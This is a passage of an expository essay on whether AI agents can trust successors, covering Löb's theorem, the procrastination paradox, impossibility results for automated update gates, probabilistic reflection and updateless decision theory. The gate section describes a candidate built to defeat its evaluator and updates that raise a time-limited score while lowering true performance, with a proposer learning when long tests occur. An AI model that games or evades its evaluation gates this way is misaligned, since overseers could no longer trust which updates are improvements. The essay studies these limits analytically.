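A stronger system can prove that a weaker one is trustworthy. T<sub>1</sub> is T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true, T<sub>2</sub> is T<sub>1</sub> plus the same assumption about T<sub>1</sub>, and so on. If A reasons in T<sub>10</sub>, it can approve a successor that reasons in T<sub>9</sub>, which can approve one that reasons in T<sub>8</sub>. After ten generations the line reaches T and can go no further. Starting higher only delays this, even at the levels mathematicians have defined beyond all the finite ones, because any descent from those levels also ends after a finite number of steps.

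The later generations also lose real ability. One example is a game in which a player cuts heads off a branching hydra that grows new ones in response. The player eventually wins with any strategy. Peano arithmetic can prove this for any particular height of hydra, but not for all heights at once. The next system up can, because Peano arithmetic can verify that it has a proof for each height, and the next system includes the assumption that those proofs are right. A successor meant to improve on its parent would therefore, in the weaker system, be unable to reach a conclusion that its parent reached easily.

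Suppose A loosens the test and counts an action as acceptable if it is safe *or* if T proves that it is acceptable. Every action then passes. The looser test is appealing because a chain of such proofs seems bound to reach an action that is actually safe. But for any action, T can prove from the definition that if T proves the action acceptable, then it is acceptable. By Löb's theorem, T then proves that the action is acceptable.

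### Ways around the obstacle

Trust can't run downwards forever, and the simplest way to make it run upwards also fails. In this version, each system in an endless series assumes that the next one is trustworthy, and all the systems have the same axioms except for their own numbers. The first system can then show that any of its proofs becomes a proof in the second system when every system number in it is raised by 1. Since the first system trusts the second, it must also trust itself, which makes it inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

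Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) describe a repair in which each system trusts the next only if the number *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory, which is much stronger than arithmetic. Arithmetic can prove this for any particular *n*, so each system trusts the next. But it can't prove it for all *n* at once, which blocks the trick of adding 1. The repaired systems are consistent if set theory is, but they prove that set theory contains a contradiction, so an agent that used them would believe something that almost every mathematician thinks is false.

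*Parametric polymorphism*, from the same work, introduces a number *k* about which the agent knows nothing. The agent assumes that if *k* is above zero, whatever its system proves about *k* is true of *k* − 1. Each generation uses up one unit of *k*. An outsider can show that the system is consistent for every value of *k*, so trust can last for any finite number of generations. The agent never learns how many generations are left, and it is unclear what *k* would stand for in the beliefs of a real agent.

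In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented the principle "if φ is provable, then φ" in HOL4, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They had to assume that a *large cardinal* exists, an infinity so big that standard set theory cannot prove there is one. This assumption lets them construct a model inside the logic in which everything the logic proves is true. This does not violate Löb's theorem, because the trusting system has an assumption that the trusted system lacks. With an endless hierarchy of such infinities, they could also implement a relative of parametric polymorphism.

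### The button that nobody presses

A method that gives agents full trust in their successors runs into a different problem, the *procrastination paradox*. Suppose the goal is that someone eventually presses a button. Each day, a new agent can press it or leave it to the next day's agent. Each agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action achieves the goal, and each fully trusts its successor's proofs.

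Monday's agent knows that Tuesday's agent will choose an option only after proving that it leads to someone pressing the button. Because Monday's agent trusts that proof, it can prove that someone will press the button even if it does nothing today, so its own rule allows it to do nothing. Tuesday's agent reasons the same way about Wednesday's, and so on, so no agent ever presses the button.

In the discussion of *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a reader objects that this is simply a bad proof, because it shows how each agent passes responsibility to the next but not that the chain ever ends. If the universe is finite, or if the first agent builds in a rule that ends the chain, someone will press the button. If the deadline is Friday, for instance, that day's agent can't leave the button to a successor. The reader wonders why the paradox is a problem at all.

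The diagnosis is right, but a deadline is itself a countdown, which the workarounds were meant to avoid. Agents that reason in T<sub>10</sub>, T<sub>9</sub> and so on would press the button too, because the last one can't trust a successor to do it. The problem arises when designers want trust to last indefinitely and the goal has no deadline. A research system could face an ordinary version of this problem if its goal were to check its results "eventually" and each version could prove that a later one would check them.

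Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Procrastination Paradox*, reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that shows the difficulty is general. If every theory in an endless series contains Peano arithmetic and proves that the next is sound, then all of them have only *nonstandard models*. This means their axioms can hold only in a number system with extra "numbers" larger than any that one can reach by counting up from 0. Such theories may be free of contradictions, but some of what they prove is false of the ordinary numbers. In the story of the button, an agent could prove that someone presses it on some day *n*, when the only *n* that fits would be a day that never comes. The repaired systems above have the same flaw, because the proof of the contradiction they attribute to set theory would have to be longer than any number one can reach by counting.

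All of this applies to agents that insist on proof. Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that probabilistic reasoning avoids the Löbian obstacle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that trust a successor because of its expected utility.

### A candidate that defeats the gate

AI companies generally judge a new version by testing it rather than by formal proof, and they increasingly automate the judgement. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask what any automated test could guarantee. In their model, a *gate* decides whether to replace the current program *p* with a candidate *q*. The gate can be any program that always finishes and outputs either "accept" or "reject", such as a set of tests or an AI reviewer. They want the gate to be *sound*, which means that it accepts only candidates that are truly better than *p*, and *complete*,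 which means that it accepts every such candidate.

A very simple score shows the problem. Give a program 1 point if it outputs 1 on input 0, and no points if it outputs something else or runs forever. Suppose *p* scores 0. The candidate *q* contains a copy of the gate and of its own code. It runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts *q* and 1 if the gate rejects *q*.

If the gate accepts *q*, then *q* scores 0 and is not an improvement, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects *q*, then *q* scores 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is not complete. Therefore no gate can be both sound and complete. This is the same argument as for program C, with the gate in place of the predictor. It also works for any other score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program scores higher than another.

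The result is close to *Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It states that no program can decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For a fixed *p*, being better than *p* is a property of this kind. Moser and colleagues accept that their first theorem nearly restates Rice's for a gate that judges candidates one at a time. They describe their proof techniques as classical and claim novelty only for the model of self-improvement and its consequences, including the explicit candidate that defeats the gate. They provide computer-checked proofs of their three main theorems.

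A company may need only one improvement from a list rather than a verdict on every candidate, a case Rice's theorem doesn't cover. Suppose a search program must pick an improvement whenever the list contains one, and may read the code of whatever generates the list. Moser and colleagues construct a generator whose first proposal runs the search program, outputs 0 if the search picks that proposal, and outputs 1 otherwise. All its other proposals are copies of *p*. If the search picks the first proposal, that proposal outputs 0 and is not an improvement. If the search picks anything else, or nothing, the first proposal outputs 1 and the search has missed the only improvement on the list.

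Letting the gate use randomness doesn't avoid the problem either. Suppose a gate tosses coins and has at most a one-third chance of being wrong about each candidate. A program could try every possible sequence of coin tosses, calculate the exact probability that the gate accepts a candidate, and accept the candidate if that probability is at least one half. This program would be a gate that never errs and uses no randomness, which the first theorem rules out.

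Hiding the gate's code makes it harder to build a candidate that defeats the gate, but such a candidate still exists, and a proposer can learn about the gate from its verdicts. The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person, because the model doesn't represent people as programs. They therefore give no evidence on whether human reviewers would do better.

### Does anyone need a universal gate?

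A sensible developer wouldn't deliberately build a successor that runs the company's tests on itself and then does the opposite of what they predict. Developers also only need a gate that works for the few programs they have trained, not for every possible program. Moser and colleagues agree that their impossibility results concern the worst case. They don't claim that self-improvement is impossible or that useful gates can't exist for restricted kinds of program.

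They argue that the worst case is realistic because a system that proposes updates can learn what the gate rewards by querying the reviewer, adapting to past verdicts or reading the reviewer's comments. This is a fair point about accepting bad updates, but *q* is an odd model of a system that games its tests. The proof needs *q* to be bad if the gate accepts it and good if the gate rejects it. A system that games its tests has a reason to look better than it is, but no reason to be good only when it is rejected. A gate that rejects *q* also lets nothing bad through, and loses only an improvement that would have stopped being one if accepted.

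For safety, soundness matters far more than completeness. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a gate that rejects every update is sound. A more useful gate accepts only updates that come with a proof of improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, proposed in 2003, for example, rewrites its own code only after finding a proof that the rewrite will raise its expected utility.

Moser and colleagues show that requiring a proof of improvement will exclude infinitely many real improvements. Under their simple score, proving that *q* is better than *p* requires proving that *p* never outputs 1, which may be because *p* runs forever. No fixed proof system can prove all true statements of this kind. A company could accept this limit if enough useful improvements could still be proved. Amin is optimistic about the approach in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*. She argues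 that if every self-modification has to carry a proof, one can prove properties of a system even though it rewrites itself, and that progress in verification and language models makes the idea worth revisiting.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) is far more pessimistic. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, he argues that no algorithm can determine whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next self-modification, because Rice's theorem also applies to the property of staying safe. He infers that only narrow systems, whose behavior has stopped changing, can have lasting certificates of safety. In his view, a more capable supervisor wouldn't help, because it would need a supervisor of its own.

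But Rice's theorem rules out only a method that gives the right answer for every system. A developer can still design a particular system so that its safety is provable, much as programmers can prove that a particular program will halt even though no method decides this for all programs. Gumbau Mezquita discusses designs that require proofs, and says they sacrifice generality, speed or exactness. His theorem doesn't settle the practical question of whether that sacrifice is too great.

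The Löbian obstacle returns if a system may also replace the gate, because it would then have to prove that the new gate's future verdicts are trustworthy. In a comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, a reader suggests assuming a fixed top level in the learning algorithm, which could still let the rest of the system become very powerful. People who trust T could then install a proof checker at the top, so no agent would have to prove inside T that T is right. But the system could never improve the checker or the mathematics behind it. Even a perfect checker would have nothing to check for A, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a safe research plan.

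### Rising scores and falling performance

Real tests have time limits, and these remove the impossibility. Suppose a gate limits the time for generating each of up to 50 candidates, runs each one for at most a million steps, and scores only what it outputs within those steps. The gate can then try them all. Moser and colleagues prove that this procedure only picks candidates that beat *p* on the time-limited score, and always finds one if any of the candidates does. The self-defeating candidate no longer works because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which takes more than a million steps, so it runs out of time and scores 0. As with Lewis and Richardson's predictor and subject, the result depends on which one can finish first, and the time limit ensures that the gate does.

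These guarantees cover only the time-limited score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise that score but lower the true score. Suppose the original program solves all ten tasks but exceeds the time limit on each. Every update brings one task under the time limit and breaks another.

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Failed | Measured score | True score |
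|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Update 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Update 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Update 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Update 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Update 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each of the five updates meets the gate's standard, so the gate accepts them all, but together they remove half of what the program could do. The same construction works for any even number of tasks.

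None of these programs runs the gate or has information about it, and the gate doesn't have to handle every possible program, so the objection that real successors don't try to defeat their tests doesn't apply here. The construction shows only that such a decline is possible, and Moser and colleagues don't measure how often it happens. But it requires nothing more unusual than a test that can't detect slow successes, and a company that frequently updates its systems has good reason to keep its tests short.

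This is closer to A's situation than the self-defeating candidate is. The data line takes a long time to produce results. If A's company judges each new version by what it achieves within a month, it could accept a series of versions that each produce results a little sooner but are a little worse at long projects. Even a perfectly honest A would approve its successor if it used the same test.

A longer test would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the routine tests short and occasionally repeating the evaluation with much more time. They leave open how fast the true score could fall between the long tests if the system proposing the updates learns when those tests occur.

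## Can an agent trust its later choices without proof?

The Löbian obstacle keeps an agent that requires proof from trusting its later choices. An agent that reasons with probabilities can leave a choice to its later self without proof, as long as it expects that choice to turn out at least as well as any it could impose now.

### Löb's theorem with probabilities

The proof of Löb's theorem requires that whenever T proves a statement φ, it also proves that it has proved φ. In 2013 Armstrong asked what happens to this requirement when "T proves φ" becomes "the agent gives φ a probability of at least 90%".

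The step then needs a small margin, because an agent that gives a sentence exactly 90% can be sure that its probability is above 89.9%, or 89.99%, but not of the exact figure. Löb's proof uses a sentence L, which now means "if my probability for L is at least 90%, then φ". Because of the margin, the proof only reaches "if my probability for L is at least 90.1%, then φ", which is slightly weaker than L. In the original proof the two sentences match, which establishes L and then φ. Here they differ however small the margin is, so the proof stops.

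Armstrong showed with an example that no other proof of Löb's theorem for probabilities could work either. An agent that can prove 0 ≠ 1, and knows that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, can prove that its probability for "0 = 1" is below 90%. It can therefore prove "if my probability for '0 = 1' is at least 90%, then 0 = 1", because the first half is false. If Löb's theorem held for probabilities, the agent could then prove that 0 = 1. There is no such example in ordinary logic, since T can't prove that it will never prove 0 = 1.

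Two identical agents of this kind could trust each other to within an arbitrarily small margin, so trust need not weaken from one generation to the next as it did from T<sub>10</sub> to T<sub>9</sub>. This assumes that an agent can have consistent probabilities about its own probabilities, which isn't obvious.

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved that consistent probabilities of this kind exist. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski, who showed that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express "this sentence is false". *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* presents the scheme as a new approach to the Löbian obstacle.

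The scheme requires the agent's probabilities to obey the usual laws, and adds a rule about self-knowledge:

if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P("*a* < P(φ) < *b*") = 1.

If the agent's probability for a sentence lies strictly inside some range, the agent is certain that it does, but it need not know the exact value. Always knowing the exact value would lead to a contradiction for a sentence G that means "my probability for G is below 1". If the probability were 1, the agent would be certain that G is false, and if it were below 1, the agent would be certain that G is true. Under the weaker rule, the agent gives G a probability of 1 and is mistakenly certain that this probability is below 1, though by less than any amount one could name.

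A reader commented that the proof in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* doesn't show that the language can define these probabilities. If it can't, the scheme may have moved the problem into an outside language instead of solving it. The proof also gives no method for calculating the probabilities. When Christiano and his co-authors announced the scheme, they hadn't yet worked out whether it would let an agent approve a successor, and Armstrong had shown only that one obstacle was absent.

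### Having no wish to interfere

Demski and colleagues tried to supply the missing positive result. They define one agent as trusting another if, given the chance to modify the other, it would not prefer to. Whether an agent trusts another therefore depends on which modifications are available. A might not want to settle its mid-December decision in advance but still want to give its later self a better memory.

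An agent's properties tile if each version of the agent trusts the next, even when the available modifications could remove those properties. A property rarely tiles alone. For example, if the argument that an agent will keep its safety checks depends on how it makes decisions, its way of making decisions must persist too.

The definition also applies between people and AI systems. A person trusts an AI system in this sense if they have no reason to wish it had been built differently. An AI system trusts a person if it does not want to interfere when that person tries to change it or shut it down. This kind of trust does not show that an agent's aims are good, because an agent with harmful aims can trust a successor that shares them.

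### Choosing what one would have committed to

Some agents would want to modify their later selves even if they could predict them perfectly. A puzzle called *counterfactual mugging* shows why. Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100, but only if you would have paid the $10 after heads.

Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10. Agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory, the two most popular theories of rational choice, then refuse to pay. Such an agent, if it foresees this before the toss, would want to alter itself so that it pays, which means its way of making decisions doesn't tile.

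*Updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes the conflict. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything about its situation, so it uses its original probabilities and pays the $10.

Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, considers one situation at a time. On observing *o*, it picks the action *a* with the highest value of

E[utility | I do *a* when I observe *o*].

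This can go wrong when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and then chooses again after being told that this is the second time. It gets $10 if it pressed green both times, $5 if it pressed red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it originally assigned a 20% chance to pressing green the first time, then the second time green is worth 0.2 × $10 = $2 and red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4, so it presses red. Red looks better whenever the chance of green is below one third, so an agent that expects to press red both times will do so and get $5 instead of $10.

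The trap exists only because the agent is told "this is the second time," which makes the two situations different. If the situations looked identical, one decision would determine both presses, and UDT 1.0 would choose green.

In 2010 Dai corrected the problem with UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole *policy*, a list that gives an action for every possible observation. It picks the policy π with the highest value of

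E[utility | my policy is π].

The button problem has four possible policies. Pressing green both times earns $10, pressing red both times earns $5, and either mixture earns nothing, so an agent using UDT 1.1 presses green both times.

### A theorem with no later choice in it

UDT 1.1 tiles, and the proof takes a few lines. Demski and colleagues treat self-modification as an action that forces the agent's response to some other observation. For example, a robot might rewire itself with a soldering iron so that it always turns left at a certain junction. It could produce the same outward behavior by pretending to solder and then choosing to turn left when it got there. Every self-modifying policy has a counterpart that behaves identically without any modification.

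The proof assumes that the world is *fair*, meaning that results depend only on how the agent behaves. A fair world can have penalties for walking east, because agents can walk another way, but not for running on code written in C++. In a fair world, a self-modifying policy is worth the same as a counterpart that behaves the same way without self-modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, since an unfair world could have penalties for tiling.

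Demski and colleagues call this result "not very satisfying". UDT 1.1 makes every decision in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a later choice that it can't predict. To use this method, A would have to choose, on 1 December, a response to every possible trial result. With 30 possible results and two responses to each, A would have to compare 2<sup>30</sup> policies, more than a billion.

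UDT 1.0 makes each decision when it comes up, so its earlier self has later choices to trust. Demski and colleagues first prove that it tiles if two conditions hold: the world is fair, and whenever another policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in that policy also looks at least as good when considered separately. The second condition excludes the red-button trap, where pressing green both times is better overall but each green press looks worse separately. They accept the proof but reject it as an explanation of trust, because it comes close to assuming that the agent thinks its own decisions are good.

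### Five assumptions

In their main theorem, UDT 1.0 has more to reason about. Suppose A chooses which trial to run on 1 December, and can also lock in then whether it will stay with the data line or switch in mid-December. Its best specific plan is to run a wide trial and then stay, which it values at 7. The theorem shows that, under five assumptions, A has no reason to lock in the second step.

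*Limited Self-Modification* allows each modification to fix only one later response, and that response can't be another self-modification. A can lock in its decision for one trial result, but it can't retrain itself.

*Fine-Grained Fairness* requires that locking in a decision be worth exactly as much as making the same decision later without the lock. This condition would fail if B could read A's code and yielded to A only when it found a real lock in that code. A would then have a reason to bind itself even if it trusted its later judgement completely.

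*Faith in Joint Argmax*, the most demanding of the five, requires A to value its later choice at least as highly as the best specific action it could lock in. ("Argmax" means the option that gives the highest value.)

*Action Coordination* requires A to be certain that whichever later action looks best by itself is also part of the best overall plan. With the buttons, red looks best by itself but the best plan uses green, so the assumption fails.

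*Knowledge of Decision Procedure* requires A to be certain that it will follow UDT 1.0, but not to know which action UDT 1.0 will pick. As in Hájek's reply to Levi, an agent can be certain of its decision rule and still have to work out which action the rule recommends.

The proof compares locking in with leaving the choice open:

1. By fairness, running the wide trial and locking in "stay" is worth the same as running it and staying anyway, which is 7. No other lock is worth more, because 7 is the value of the best plan.
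2. By faith, running the trial and later taking whichever action belongs to the best plan is worth at least 7, even if A doesn't yet know which action that is.
3. By coordination, this is the action that UDT 1.0 will pick when the time comes.
4. A knows that it will follow UDT 1.0, so simply running the trial is worth at least 7, and locking in adds nothing.

Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches. The theorem also allows ties. If locking in the choice and leaving it open are both worth exactly 7, A doesn't prefer to modify itself, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

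### Seven against six

The second step fails if A doubts its later self. Suppose A assigns a value of 7 to staying and 4 to switching, and thinks there is a one-third chance that its later self will switch. Leaving the choice to its later self is then worth ⅔ × 7 + ⅓ × 4 = 6, while locking in "stay" is worth 7, so A locks it in.

This calculation assumes that the later self picks at random, as RandomBlue does. Suppose instead that A's figure of 4 for switching is an average, with a one-third chance that switching is worth 10 and a two-thirds chance that it is worth 1, and A has not yet worked out which. If its later self will work this out and switch only when switching is worth 10, A still forecasts a one-third chance of a switch. But leaving the choice open is now worth ⅔ × 7 + ⅓ × 10 = 8, one point more than locking in "stay".

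Faith in Joint Argmax requires the agent to value its later choice at 7 or more, so a valuation of 6 is too low. This requirement is modest when there are only two options. But suppose A's later self will choose among a million experiments, and A would value the best one at 9 if it examined them all. A must then value its later choice at 9 or more without having examined them. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They concede that the assumption is "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle", because the agent need not know its later action but must judge the action's quality as well as if it did.

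An agent that can lock in only the options it has examined presumably needs less faith in its later choice, since it only has to value that choice as highly as the best of those options. The assumption also sets no upper limit on that value. An agent that values its later choice at 20 satisfies the assumption, and will leave the choice to its later self even if that self turns out to choose very badly. So the theorem gives conditions under which an agent trusts itself, but it doesn't show that the trust is deserved.

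### Replacing omniscience with learning

The theorem also needs an agent that can reason about its own expectations, since step 2 places one expectation inside another. Christiano's scheme would allow this without contradiction, but no computer could run it. Demski and colleagues therefore hope to rebuild the theorem on logical induction, whose probabilities a computer can calculate in principle.

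Their plan is hard to make updateless. A UDT agent acts on its original probabilities, but a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything, because it has not yet had time to compute much. An agent that kept using those prices would base its choices on nearly arbitrary numbers. It needs to use what it has worked out since, except where ignoring it is the better policy, as in counterfactual mugging.

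A version of the puzzle with a biased coin illustrates the behavior Demski and colleagues want. You don't know the bias, but Omega shows you some practice tosses that suggest a 95% chance of heads. Suppose Omega decides about the $100 by asking what you would do after seeing those same tosses. Paying then costs 0.95 × $10 = $9.50 on average and brings in 0.05 × $100 = $5, so you should refuse. You should pay only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. Suppose instead that Omega averages over all the practice tosses you might have seen. Then the tosses you saw don't matter, and you should pay, as you would with a fair coin. UDT 1.1 gets both cases right because it uses the evidence exactly when Omega does. Demski and colleagues want an agent that treats the results of its own thinking in the same way, but they don't yet know how to specify one.

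It is also unclear what such an agent "observes" when it only thinks for longer. One suggestion is to treat its entire list of current beliefs as the observation. But a logical inductor expresses its beliefs as prices, and a sentence listing all of tomorrow's prices is far longer than any sentence it has priced today. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat proposed rules for pricing these long sentences so that each day's price changes become an ordinary update on new evidence. The rules are too permissive, since an agent could satisfy them while being certain that its prices will never change. Earlier work by Demski and Martín Soto produced a version of UDT for this setting, but it was not very good and had no tiling theorem.

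### Attempts since 2025

Scott Garrabrant, a co-inventor of logical induction, suggested that communication between instances of a UDT agent could strengthen the theorems, and Demski has since pursued this idea. *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025) records that his first proof sketch was wrong and that he discarded several formal drafts. On his page for the MATS research programme, Demski still refers to "fundamental unknowns" about how one agent can trust another.

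*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unreviewed draft, claims to weaken the central assumption. It is self-published on the website of a mathematics PhD student who signs himself Ed. His listed projects include a paper on cyclic ablation, which identifies him as Eduard Kapelko, the only author of *Cyclic Ablation* (2025).

Kapelko's first result is that if A's faith falls short by some amount, locking in can look better by at most that amount, because the later of the four steps above don't magnify the error. With 6 in place of 7, A would gain at most 1 by interfering. He then considers an agent that repeatedly faces the same kind of choice and learns from the results. He argues that, under further conditions, the average shortfall over all rounds shrinks to zero.

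One of those conditions is that the agent's later choice does not depend on its earlier one. His counterexample shows why he needs it. Suppose a wide trial is worth 0.9 if A later stays and 0.2 if it switches, while a narrow trial is worth 0.8 if A stays and 0.1 if it switches. The wide trial is better whether A stays or switches. But if A expects to switch after a wide trial and stay after a narrow one, it compares 0.2 with 0.8 and runs the narrow one.

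The draft offers two ways to do without this condition. The agent can trust itself only in a limited set of situations, where its current action is best whatever it does later, though that set may exclude the best overall outcome. Or it can commit to repeatedly trying every combination of actions, at a rate that falls towards zero. This second approach resembles the remedy for the five-and-ten problem and needs rewards that stay stable while the agent learns.

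Kapelko acknowledges that an agent that acts only once cannot use the second route, and A is close to that position in mid-December. As with logical induction, the guarantee concerns the long run and allows a large error in any one round. The draft keeps the limit of one forced response per modification and assumes that the earlier and later agents share one set of prices. The January version will have its own prices, a case Kapelko lists among his open questions.

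## Why can rivals not simply learn to predict each other?

System A can at least expect its mid-December self to want roughly what it wants now, but it can't expect B to share those goals, and B may be forecasting A in turn. Each can try to think one step further than the other, and this can continue indefinitely.

### Holmes and Moriarty

In 1928 Morgenstern illustrated this with a chase from a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes is on a train from London that stops at Canterbury on the way to Dover, where he can catch a boat to the Continent. His enemy Moriarty is following on a special train and will kill him if they get off at the same station. Holmes would prefer Dover, but Moriarty knows that, so Holmes should get off at Canterbury. Moriarty can work that out too, so Holmes should stay on to Dover, and so on. In the story, Holmes gets off at Canterbury and Moriarty's train goes past. Morgenstern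 argued that neither man could out-think the other, because any reasoning open to Holmes is also open to an equally clever Moriarty.

Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann solved the game in 1944 by letting Holmes and Moriarty randomise their choice of station. They gave Moriarty a payoff of 100 for catching Holmes, −50 if Holmes escapes through Dover, and 0 if Holmes gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty goes on. Holmes's payoffs are the same numbers with the signs reversed. At the only fixed point, Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 60% and Holmes gets off at Canterbury with probability 60%. Moriarty's expected payoff is then 40 at either station, and Holmes has a 48% chance of dying.

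Game theorists call such a fixed point a *Nash equilibrium*, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. Calculating an equilibrium doesn't explain how two rivals would come to play it. Holmes makes only one journey, but A and B face each other every quarter, so they might learn from experience.

### A grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved the most hopeful result. Their players repeat the same game forever, see each other's past moves, and value later payoffs less. A strategy is a rule that gives a move, or probabilities for moves, after every possible history. Each player starts with a *prior* (credences about the rival's strategy), updates it by the rules of probability, and plays a best response to the updated credences.

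If each player's prior gives positive probability to the rival's actual strategy, the players eventually predict each other's play accurately, and their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium. When a rival randomises, accurate prediction means getting the probability of each move right, not predicting which move the rival will make.

Kalai and Lehrer call their condition a *grain of truth*, and the grain can be very small. Suppose A gives a one-in-a-million chance to the exact rule B follows, and otherwise thinks B tosses a fair coin. Each correct prediction by the rule doubles the odds in its favour. After 20 quarters A thinks the rule about as likely as the coin, and after 30 it is 99.9% sure of the rule. But if A starts by giving the rule a probability of zero, no evidence will raise it.

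The condition is much harder to meet than it looks, because B's real strategy is itself a best response to B's prior about A. A's prior therefore has to include the strategy B arrives at by reasoning about A, and vice versa. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a wide class of strategies that also contains the best responses to priors over that class.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small class that works in the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose A and B can share their trial results each quarter, and sharing lowers the sharer's payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3. Each then gets 2 if both share and 0 if neither does.

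Suppose each system considers only strategies of the form "share until quarter *t*, then stop, and stop forever if the other system ever fails to share". If A expects B to stop in quarter 10, A's best response is to stop in quarter 9, which is also a strategy of this form. Each system's best response has this form whatever its prior over these strategies.

However, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that once the class includes strategies that copy the opponent's last action, it no longer contains the best response. For instance, if B might be a copier, A may do best to share again after a breakdown and see whether B follows, which no strategy in the original class would do.

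Including every possible strategy doesn't work either, because there are too many for a prior to give each one a positive probability, just as no list can contain every decimal number between 0 and 1. A single pair of equilibrium strategies meets the condition, but then the players start out knowing what they were supposed to learn.

### The best response that won't fit

A natural compromise is to consider only strategies that a program can compute within some limit. Suppose A considers every program that picks its move within a million steps. To find its best response, A must work out what all these programs would do, which can easily take more than a million steps. If B does the same, neither system considers the other's real strategy, because that strategy takes too long to compute. Raising the limit to a billion steps lets each system consider more strategies, but also makes its own best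 response take longer to compute.

*Embedded Agency* argues that an agent that is part of its world may be unable to store even one complete and correct hypothesis about that world, because the agent is smaller than the world. A faces a similar difficulty with a single rival about as large as itself.

*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 1996) shows that even in matching pennies, players who best respond to what they learn can end up using strategies their rivals never considered. Suppose each player thinks the other will always play heads, always play tails, or toss a fair coin every time. Either player could then learn to predict any of these three strategies. But a best response depends on what the player learns, and none of the three does.

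One best response for the matcher is to play either side in the first round, then keep playing the side the mismatcher showed in that round. The mismatcher can do the reverse and keep playing the side the matcher did not show. If the matcher starts with heads and the mismatcher with tails, both play tails from the second round on. The matcher sees only tails, correctly predicts more tails, and wins each of these rounds.

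The mismatcher has seen heads followed by tails, which rules out both constant strategies. It concludes that the matcher is tossing a fair coin, and nothing it sees later can change that belief. Tails is as good as heads against a fair coin, so it keeps playing tails and expects to win half the time. It loses every round after the first, even though it updates its beliefs correctly and plays a best response to them.

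### Nachbar's theorem

Adding more strategies to the priors doesn't solve the problem if the resulting class of strategies is what Nachbar calls *neutral*. A neutral class doesn't depend on the payoffs, is defined the same way for each player, and doesn't shrink when a player gets more actions. If it contains a strategy, it also contains trivial variants, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped. For every strategy that randomises, it also contains a deterministic one that only makes moves the randomising strategy might make.

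Suppose A's strategy is a program in such a class. Then B's class contains a program that runs A's calculation and picks whichever move is worst for A. Against that program, A would lose every round of matching pennies. If A's prior allows it to learn to predict that program, A will eventually foresee a run of losses and want to change its strategy. So A's strategy was not a best response to its prior.

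The theorem covers two-player games in which no player has an action that is always at least as good as every other. If players care little enough about the future, no prior lets a player learn to predict every strategy in a neutral class and also have a best response inside that class. For some games, including matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, this holds however patient the players are. A and B's original choice between data and architecture also meets Nachbar's condition for patient players, because A gets only 4 when B matches its choice but could secure an average of 7 by tossing a coin. The theorem does not cover the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is always better, so a class like the one above can exist.

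Any standard limit on complexity produces a neutral class. Nachbar also considers the class of all non-random strategies that a computer could carry out. If a player's prior gives weight to all of them, no computer could carry out a best response to that prior, or even a close approximation to one.

Nachbar's theorem allows for successful prediction, as when players in a Nash equilibrium predict each other, but it shows that open-minded priors aren't enough to ensure it. The players need priors that leave out the right strategies for the particular game, so they have to coordinate to some extent before they start learning. A and B may already have done so, since they learned from much the same research. For example, if both already expect B's company to take the data line, they can settle into a stable arrangement at once. But that expectation comes from their shared background, and Nachbar's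 theorem gives no reason to think they would have reached it by learning from each other's moves.

### Not knowing what the rival wants

In Nachbar's model, players know each other's payoffs. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, drop this assumption. Their result is stronger because it assumes nothing about the players' priors or how they learn from past moves.

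Take matching pennies again, but suppose the matcher values a match on heads at 1.02 and a match on tails at 1, and the mismatcher doesn't know these figures. The mismatcher's payoffs are similarly private. The argument is easiest to follow for players who care only about the current round:

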